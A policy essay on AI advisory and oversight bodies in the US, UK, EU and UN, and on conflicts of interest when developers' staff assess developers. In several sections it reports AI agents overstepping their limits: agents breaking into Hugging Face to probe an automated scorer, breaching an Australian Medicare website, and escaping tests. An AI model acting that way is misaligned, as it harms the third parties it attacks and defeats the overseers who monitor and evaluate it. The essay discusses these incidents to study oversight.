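The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose name uses the president's preferred term for AI, asked the council for a risk report. At its first meeting, in October 2026, the Force agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. There was no sign of a finished report by early December.

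The 13 members are unlikely to write it themselves. If each worked five days a year, they would provide 65 person-days, less than a third of one official's working year. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research centre in Washington, have largely prepared its reports. The council has also had a small staff of its own. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the record of a meeting in April 2024, lists five staff members.

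The council has no biologists. The institute's staff could consult some, but the council's members would still have to judge the draft. Martinis can ask hard questions about physics, and Huang about chips. The members most need to question the draft's claims about biology, though, and none of the 13 is an obvious person to notice a weak argument about whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

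Several members know a great deal about the control of models, but the report's conclusions could affect their companies' costs. Zuckerberg might reasonably warn that a proposed test would delay every new model by three months, and someone without a stake would have to check whether that was true. The council could ask Meta's engineers for the facts and leave the conclusion to members with no tie to a developer or supplier, but very few of the present members meet that condition.

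### David Sacks and the 130-day limit

Before Sacks co-chaired the council, he advised the president on AI from inside the White House. He took that post in January 2025 as a special government employee, with the usual limit of 130 days a year, about half of a full-time job.

That makes him hard to classify. He worked far more than a committee member who gives five days a year, and he had an official's access to the president and to draft policies. But he remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures, which a regular official could hardly have done. Congress designed the lighter ethics rules for outside experts the government needs occasionally, and those rules fit less well when the expert spends half the week leading a policy.

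The White House gave Sacks waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI while he kept some of his investments. He and his firm sold others. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said he had no conflict of interest. Under the definition used here, he had one whether or not the investments affected his advice.

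The president might have lost his adviser under a stricter rule. Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories would not take a full-time post in 1951, and a successful investor has even more to give up. It is less clear how much scientific advice the president would have lost. Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist, were experts in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of models, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

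Both men stepped down in 2026. Sacks now co-chairs the council that has to produce the risk report and is an outside participant in the Force that asked for it, both part-time, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. He can therefore help set the report's questions as well as answer them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

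Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026, days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's (2026) *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

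The charter gives the Force 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will examine how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and what agencies can do about them under existing law. Officials told the *Journal* that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks. Its term can be extended, or an agency can take over its work.

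Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their careers. Clayton and all three vice chairs trained as lawyers, although Clayton first took a degree in engineering. Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded.

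The four are senior officials with access to the president, so they are well placed to coordinate departments and settle disputes between them, as the Force must. But none of them is a scientist, so they depend on somebody else to tell them whether a company's account of an incident is technically believable.

They also have other full-time government jobs, so they can give AI only part of their time. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Ferguson enforces competition and consumer law. Like a committee, a task force of such officials can meet every few weeks and tell others what to do, but its members then have to return to their main jobs.

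The task force has met regularly so far. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November it discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

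The full-time evaluators work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it took its present name in 2026.

Its job changed when it was first renamed. Under Biden, it was meant to advance the science of AI safety with companies, academics and civil society. According to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), Lutnick made it "industry's primary point of contact" and asked it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. It also has to find security weaknesses in American models. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role with nuclear power.

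The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reported on 8 November. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for the computing power that tests require. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may want a strong evaluator because a government test can reassure customers and may persuade politicians that they do not need a stricter law.

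The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs both organisations. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The centre's reporting line is changing too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, around April to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated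 Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

Closeness to the White House could help the centre, as it helped Killian's staff, who were more useful because they knew which decisions were coming. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. Britain moved its institute to the Cabinet Office in the same year. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president.

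Formal responsibility matters more here than distance. If Lutnick is legally in charge but the staff take instructions from Kratsios, each can tell Congress that the other made a decision. An informal arrangement also leaves few documents to check later. A regular publication schedule would be a partial safeguard, because outsiders could notice if a critical report failed to appear, but the centre gave up regular publication before the move.

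### Work without a full-time owner

Testing AI agents is the clearest example of a job that part-time advisers cannot do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for it, even for an agent that books a flight. An evaluator has to examine every step the agent took, because an agent that books the right flight may still have made a serious mistake, such as paying with the wrong person's card. Repeating this over thousands of runs, on models that change every few months, takes a permanent staff. The United States has such a staff, but it is small and has no permanent head.

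No one is clearly responsible for checking whether the companies keep the promises in the accord. The companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But they will choose and pay the auditors themselves, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has left if companies build their own evaluation teams and hire outside ones. A government evaluator could check a sample of the auditors' work, but it would need the staff and a right to see the models.

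Incident reports should also go to a permanent body. The Force is designing the standards for them, but its term may end in February, and a company that discovers an escape needs to be able to reach someone on duty at any hour. The charter allows an agency to take over the work.

An official will also need to follow up the council's risk report, as Killian did with the recommendation that led to NASA. Kratsios is now the obvious person to do this, because he directs the science office, co-chairs the council and helps to manage the testing centre, and so can see the advice, the test results and the coming decisions. He is also responsible for science policy in every other field, from medical research to space.

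The same combination of roles made Vallance powerful during the pandemic, and it carries the same risk. If the testing centre found something alarming and the council was less concerned, Kratsios could decide which assessment the president heard. The British government chief scientific adviser at least worked alongside other departments' advisers, who could object.

### The UN scientific panel

The United States' only say over who sits on the UN's AI panel is its one vote in the General Assembly, which it used to oppose the appointments. The assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres invited applications, received more than 2,600, and proposed 40 members. The assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach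 of the UN's mandate.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, so the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries. UN employees cannot join. Officials in the UN Secretariat support the members' work.

The UN panel has a narrower job than the EU's. Each year it summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI for a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The summary is supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The panel cannot demand a company's documents, and it has no equivalent of the EU panel's qualified alert, which can start an investigation.

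Company employees may be full members. Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, serves as an individual scientist and does not represent Google. A toxicologist from a chemical company may serve on a British committee on the same terms. The limit on affiliations allows Google at most two of the 40 seats, but it applies to each company separately, so ten companies could hold 20 seats between them. The main safeguard against that is the secretary-general's choice of candidates.

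Members of the UN's panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could conflict with their work, but they do not have to give up a job at a developer. The UN therefore relies mainly on disclosure, while the EU relies on exclusion. The panels' different roles justify part of this difference. The EU's panel can help to start action against one provider, while the UN's panel writes a summary that affects all developers and binds none of them. A developer's employee on the UN's panel therefore has less to gain for her own company.

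A summary of research can still benefit a company. Developers publish a large share of the research on their own models, and the panel has to decide how much weight to give it. For example, a developer might report that its model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, while a university team with less access reports the opposite. A panel member who works for the developer may know why the university's test was poor, but she may also trust her employer's paper too much. She could explain the test to the other members and let them write the passage about the two findings.

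The wording of the panel's summary matters most to governments without their own evaluator. Britain can compare the summary with its own institute's results, but a small country may have nobody who can ask why the panel called a risk "low". The British government failed to ask the same question about Southwood's report on BSE, even though it employed far more scientists than a small country does.

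Members' disclosures do not show who funds the panel's support staff either. The staff who gather papers and draft text can influence a part-time body more than most of its members can. If a company, or a foundation with large holdings in one, paid for some of those staff, readers would need to know the donor, the amount and the conditions. The UN could publish these details without changing the panel's membership.

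### The International AI Safety Report

In another international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, company employees have less of a role in reaching the conclusions. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and its first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

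The project separates three jobs that the UN panel largely combines. A team of researchers writes the text. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on it. Outside reviewers, including staff of AI companies, also comment on drafts. The chair and the writers decide what to change.

Using a developer's staff as reviewers gives the writers much of the developer's knowledge at less risk. A reviewer from OpenAI can point out that the draft misdescribes how the company tests a model, and the writers can check the claim and correct the text. The reviewer has no vote on how serious the danger is. Comments can still bias the text, especially if companies send many long ones and universities send few. Readers could judge this better if the project published the comments with the writers' replies.

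The arrangement also depends heavily on the chair. Bengio, who holds that role, also belongs to the UN panel and the EU's scientific panel, and he has argued publicly for years that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. He need not hide that opinion, and the nominated advisers can disagree with him. But when all three bodies reach the same conclusion about a risk, a minister should not count their agreement as three independent opinions.

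## Should developers' employees sit on bodies that assess developers?

The UN's scientific panel admits developers' employees, while the EU's excludes them. Conflicts of interest matter most when a body judges whether a particular model is dangerous or what its developer must do about it. There are serious arguments for and against including developers' employees on such a body.

### The case for membership

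The argument for a seat has four premises:

1. Developers hold most of the knowledge that the body needs.
2. The government cannot get enough of this knowledge in other ways.
3. An employee with a seat brings the knowledge to the body.
4. The body can manage the employee's conflict of interest.

The conclusion depends on all four, but supporters of company members tend to defend only part of the argument. Michael Kratsios praised the "brightest minds" on the president's council, which is a claim about knowledge, while William Golden trusted "honorable people" to deal with the conflict of interest. The American ethics rule that lets a vaccine maker's chemist help write trial standards comes closest to reflecting the whole argument, but it covers only standards that affect every company alike.

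Developers clearly know more than anyone else about how they train and test their models, but they do not always know what the models are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out for a week, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and only on 20 July did it find evidence that its own agents were responsible. Supporters of membership can point out that only OpenAI had the records that explained the attack, but people outside the company had enough expertise to interpret those records.

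A developer's employee can bring expertise to an assessing body more easily than records, because employees owe their company confidentiality and cannot take its files to a meeting without permission. An employee of one developer may also know little about another's problems. Executives at other AI companies were demanding more details of the attack from OpenAI in late July, according to Fortune (2026), so a committee member from one of those companies would have had few facts to offer. Such a member could still say which records a developer normally keeps and which questions it would find easy to evade. This knowledge is valuable, but someone who left a developer last year could probably provide most of it too.

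Supporters of letting developers' employees sit on these bodies can point to studies of American medicines committees, which found that members' financial conflicts of interest seldom changed the result. However, those studies covered consultants and shareholders, not employees. Supporters might reply that an employee's interest is at least obvious, so colleagues can allow for it and the employee can withdraw when necessary. Whether withdrawal works depends on how many members have to withdraw and who is left.

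### The case for exclusion

Marty Makary removed company employees from the FDA's committees to restore trust, and Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the financial stakes of members of the president's council. To make the full case for exclusion, supporters also have to explain why ordinary safeguards, such as taking away an employee's vote, are not enough.

Members influence a committee's advice long before they vote on it. Suppose a committee is deciding how to study agents that escape from tests, and a developer's employee suggests limiting the study to models already on sale. The study would then miss the most important case, the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased prototype led it. The suggestion sounds practical, and the employee may sincerely believe it is. A record of the final vote would not show that the suggestion had narrowed the study.

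Every member influences how a committee frames its questions, and a professor may steer it towards her own research. A good chair can correct for that. But developers' employees often share an interest in narrower questions, which save all their companies money. Professors from different fields are more likely to have different interests.

A seat can also expose rivals' secrets. A Google employee on a panel that assesses an OpenAI model could learn what the model can do months before its release. The panel could restrict the documents to a few members, as the EU's does, but the employee would then vote on evidence he had not read. OpenAI would also have a good reason to give the panel as little information as possible. A body that admits one developer's employee for his knowledge may therefore get less information from all the other developers.

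Distrust can also make accurate advice useless. A minister who relies on a committee's advice to approve a model will find it hard to answer a critic who points out that the developer's employee helped write it. The US law on advisory committees requires their advice to be the result of the committee's "independent judgment", as quoted in *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on government procedure.

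A committee exists partly to give ministers advice they can defend in public, so its usefulness depends partly on its credibility. This is a reason to exclude developers' employees, but one objection is that suspicion should not decide who is competent to advise. Doctors' complaints about the FDA's hand-picked panels also showed that excluding employees does not guarantee trust. How much credibility a committee loses by including a company's employee is uncertain, and probably depends on whether its advice is what the company wanted.

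These reasons apply even if employees are honest. But they depend on the government being able to get the knowledge elsewhere, because a committee that doesn't understand the models isn't much use, even if it is trusted.

### Other ways to get developers' knowledge

Developers already have plenty of opportunities to talk to governments. Bicer (2026) reports that British ministers held more than 200 meetings with Silicon Valley firms in less than two years. Governments still have difficulty getting developers to provide information that they would prefer to keep private or have not thought to mention.

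Testimony can produce useful admissions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026, after one of the company's agents had broken into a government website. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. But the company chose the witness, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to appear. Witnesses also answer only the questions the committee thinks to ask, and they usually testify after something has gone wrong.

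A legal demand can get documents that a witness would not volunteer. On 20 August 2026, Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena with 16 requests, due by 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state used a consumer protection law and cited no federal law. Attorney General Steve Marshall said he was investigating a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

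One request was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. An investigator would most want to interview these people, but they may keep quiet next time if a state's lawyers can obtain their names. A better request would let them come forward in confidence.

Several members of Congress complained in an oversight letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, as Common Dreams reported. The EU's panel has no developers' employees, yet it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the argument that an agency without insiders would not know what to demand. Some of the panel's members had worked for developers or tested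 their models, and that experience was presumably enough to write sensible questions.

Governments can bring in insiders for longer through secondment or hiring, but a seconded employee still has a conflict of interest, and a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date.

The remaining option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, which he heads, to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month also provided for external auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. An embedded evaluator can check records and talk to staff during the work, which a committee member cannot do in a few days a year.

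Developers have given outsiders considerable access before. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, published a report on misbehaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it use their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But a company can agree to any of these arrangements, set the terms and later change its mind, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how much that weakness matters.

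### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour in the attack. It had planned for them to spend two days at its offices, but Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked there for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Their report describes what OpenAI gave them and what it did not. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning, and invited the investigators back twice when the data proved incomplete, according to METR (2026). Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. The company also let them analyse the material with its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth, equal to 4 per cent of the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

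Three investigators corrected the public account of the Hugging Face attack in six days, without needing seats on a government committee. Their 18 person-days were less than a third of what a 12-member committee provides in a year at five days per member. People had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The investigators also found that more agents had taken part than previously reported.

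The investigators did need OpenAI's permission, which no law required it to give. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the incident, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

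METR had recommended that investigators run the models involved and search the training data. OpenAI did not let them run the main model, which it said its own researchers could not access either. The investigators relied on another OpenAI model to get through so much text, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI appeared to have restricted the audit. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, and he asked whether the company had given METR any data about those posts. His complaint about the scope is fair, because a developer should not decide which questions an investigator may ask about it. But within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data than it had first offered, and METR praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming.

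An OpenAI employee on a government committee could not have fixed the problem of scope, because a researcher has no authority to open the company's files. A law could have fixed it, and Blumenthal's bill would require independent audits. The investigation also shows that developers' employees can be useful. The nine researchers helped the outsiders understand how OpenAI had assembled the data, but they did so as interviewees and had no part in writing the conclusions.

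This weakens the claim that governments can't get the knowledge without giving developers a seat, but does not refute it. OpenAI cooperated under unusual public pressure, and another company might refuse. The government could then compel that company to cooperate or do without the information. Giving the company a seat would not help if it was determined to keep its records private.

### The Medicare breach

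On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the government depended on OpenAI to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

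The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the officials most responsible for AI. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for about 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least another 29 without telling the government. The last nine days were the Australian government's own delay. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay may have done little harm. The delay could have done much more harm if the agent had found something more sensitive, or if someone else had used the same weakness in the meantime.

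Before August, an OpenAI employee on an Australian advisory committee probably could not have shortened the delay, because the employee would have known no more than the company did. After that, an employee in the right team might have heard about the breach, but would have had to choose between telling the committee and keeping the employer's confidence. A loyal employee would probably have waited, since Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected.

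A legal duty to report could have removed much of the 29-day delay, and a government contact on duty at all hours could have removed most of the nine-day delay. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI needed better monitoring for that, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed that its monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so Australia was not alone in depending on what the developer noticed and chose to report.

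### Recusal on the president's council

The case for membership also assumes that a body can manage its members' conflicts of interest. Recusal is the usual method, and the first 13 members of the American president's science council are a test case. Suppose the president asks them whether Google should release a particular model, and then about a safety rule for every frontier developer.

Lists from R&D World and AIP, and NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*, show the employers and main businesses of all 13. Private investments could disqualify more of them.

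| Members | Main tie | One Google model | Rule for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | Co-founded Google | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Zuckerberg | Runs Meta, a rival developer | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Catz, Dell, Ellison, Huang, Su | Companies sell chips, computers or computing power | Stay | Withdraw |
| Andreessen, Ehrsam, Friedberg | Invest in technology | Stay, unless they have a stake in Google or a rival | Stay, unless they have a stake in a developer or supplier |
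| DeWitte, Mumgaard | Run nuclear energy companies | Stay | Stay, unless AI data centres are important customers |
| Martinis | University physicist | Stays | Stays |
| Number left | | 8 to 11 | 1 to 6 |

The suppliers stay for the Google question because a decision about one model would hardly change how many chips the world buys, but a rule for every developer could. American law might not require all five to withdraw from a decision on such a rule, because the requirement depends on how directly the rule would affect their sales, but a committee that wanted to look impartial would ask them to.

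Eleven members, or even eight, are enough to discuss Google's model, but Brin, the only one with inside knowledge of Google, would have to withdraw. If the model came from OpenAI or Anthropic, Brin and Zuckerberg would both have to withdraw as rivals, and nobody on the council works for either company. Under the general rule, the six members who might remain are three investors, two heads of energy companies and a physicist. On the strictest count only Martinis would remain, and he could advise the president as an individual but not as a committee.

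In both cases, recusal removes the conflict but also the knowledge that justified the seat. A waiver like those Federal Register (1996) describes for advisory committee members would keep both. If most members need waivers, the committee effectively has no conflict-of-interest rule.

The president's council is an extreme example because so many of its members come from the industry. The case for membership is strongest for a large panel with few developers' employees. If they made up three of 60 members, 57 would remain when those three withdrew from a discussion, and the three could still be useful on other subjects, such as how to measure the computing power used in training. But a body that assesses developers spends most of its time on questions that affect them, so the three would have to withdraw repeatedly, and the other members could learn as much by calling them as witnesses.

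### Moves between government and developers

A government that excludes developers' employees from its committees may still have full-time staff who came from a developer or hope to join one. Exclusion might then only move the conflict of interest from the committee to the office that serves it. This objection is serious because full-time staff usually have more influence over a committee's questions and drafts than any one member does.

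People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Kratsios and some senior staff at the British AI Security Institute came from AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the government set up the institute, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Bicer, George Osborne, a former chancellor, has joined OpenAI to lead its international expansion. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, keeps a list of former Biden officials who have moved into the industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

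Acoba, the British watchdog for ministers' later jobs, warned that Sunak's role could offer "unfair access and influence". It barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic. Sunak said he would give his earnings from the two jobs to charity. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worries that technology companies are hiring former leaders to weaken regulation. None of this shows that Sunak or Osborne favoured any company while in office.

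Excluding employees from a committee is not enough, as the objection shows, but that is no reason for the government to admit them. An official who might one day work for OpenAI has a conflict of interest, but an OpenAI employee has a salary and a manager there now. Adding the employee to the committee also would not remove the official's conflict. If anything, a committee without current ties to developers is more useful when the staff have past ties, because its members can question drafts that seem too favorable to a company.

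Excluding developers' employees has one real drawback. If no committee member has recent experience of a developer, the members may defer to the few officials who do. A committee can reduce this risk by including some former employees who have sold their shares and by calling current employees as witnesses, so that members don't hear about the companies only from those officials.

### Three candidates

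It would be better to keep a safety researcher who works at a frontier developer off a panel that assesses models, because her employer can affect her pay and career, and other developers would hesitate to show the panel their results. This applies even if she is more worried about the models than most professors are, and less inclined to excuse her employer. The panel should hear from her as a witness, in private if she has concerns about her own company. A body that only summarises published research could admit her if she declared her job, as the UN's panel does, and did not help write the passages about her employer's work.

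American law would be less strict with a developer's employee if she owned no shares. The exemption for the vaccine maker's chemist might then also let her help write a rule for all developers.

A former employee who still holds shares in the developer is a more difficult candidate. He no longer has a manager there, but if a strict rule cut the company's value by 5 per cent, a $500,000 holding would lose $25,000. The EU could let him join and declare the shares, but the stricter American rule makes more sense here. He should sell before he joins. Recusal from questions about the developer would not be enough, since its shares could also rise when the panel restricts a rival. If the company is private and he cannot sell yet, the government can appoint him later and meanwhile ask him to explain how the company works.

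Of the candidates with ties to developers, academics who receive research funding are the hardest for a government to do without, because AI companies pay for a good deal of university research. The share of a laboratory's budget that comes from a developer matters more than whether it receives any money at all. If a developer provides $50,000 of a $2 million budget, the professor who runs the laboratory could lose the money without much trouble. She can serve if she declares the amount and stays out of decisions about that developer's models. If the developer provides $1.5 million, her staff depend on it for their jobs, and the government should treat her much like one of the developer's employees.

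The American exemption for committee members covers only employees, not independent contractors, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*. A professor who consults for a developer could therefore need a waiver to advise on a general rule even when the developer's own employee, with no shares, did not. It would be more sensible for a panel on frontier AI to restrict both consultants and employees.

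A developer may also give an academic free access to a model that other researchers cannot use. The access is hard to value in dollars, but her next few papers may depend on it. She should declare it, and the secretariat should ask whether the developer can withdraw it if the company dislikes her advice.
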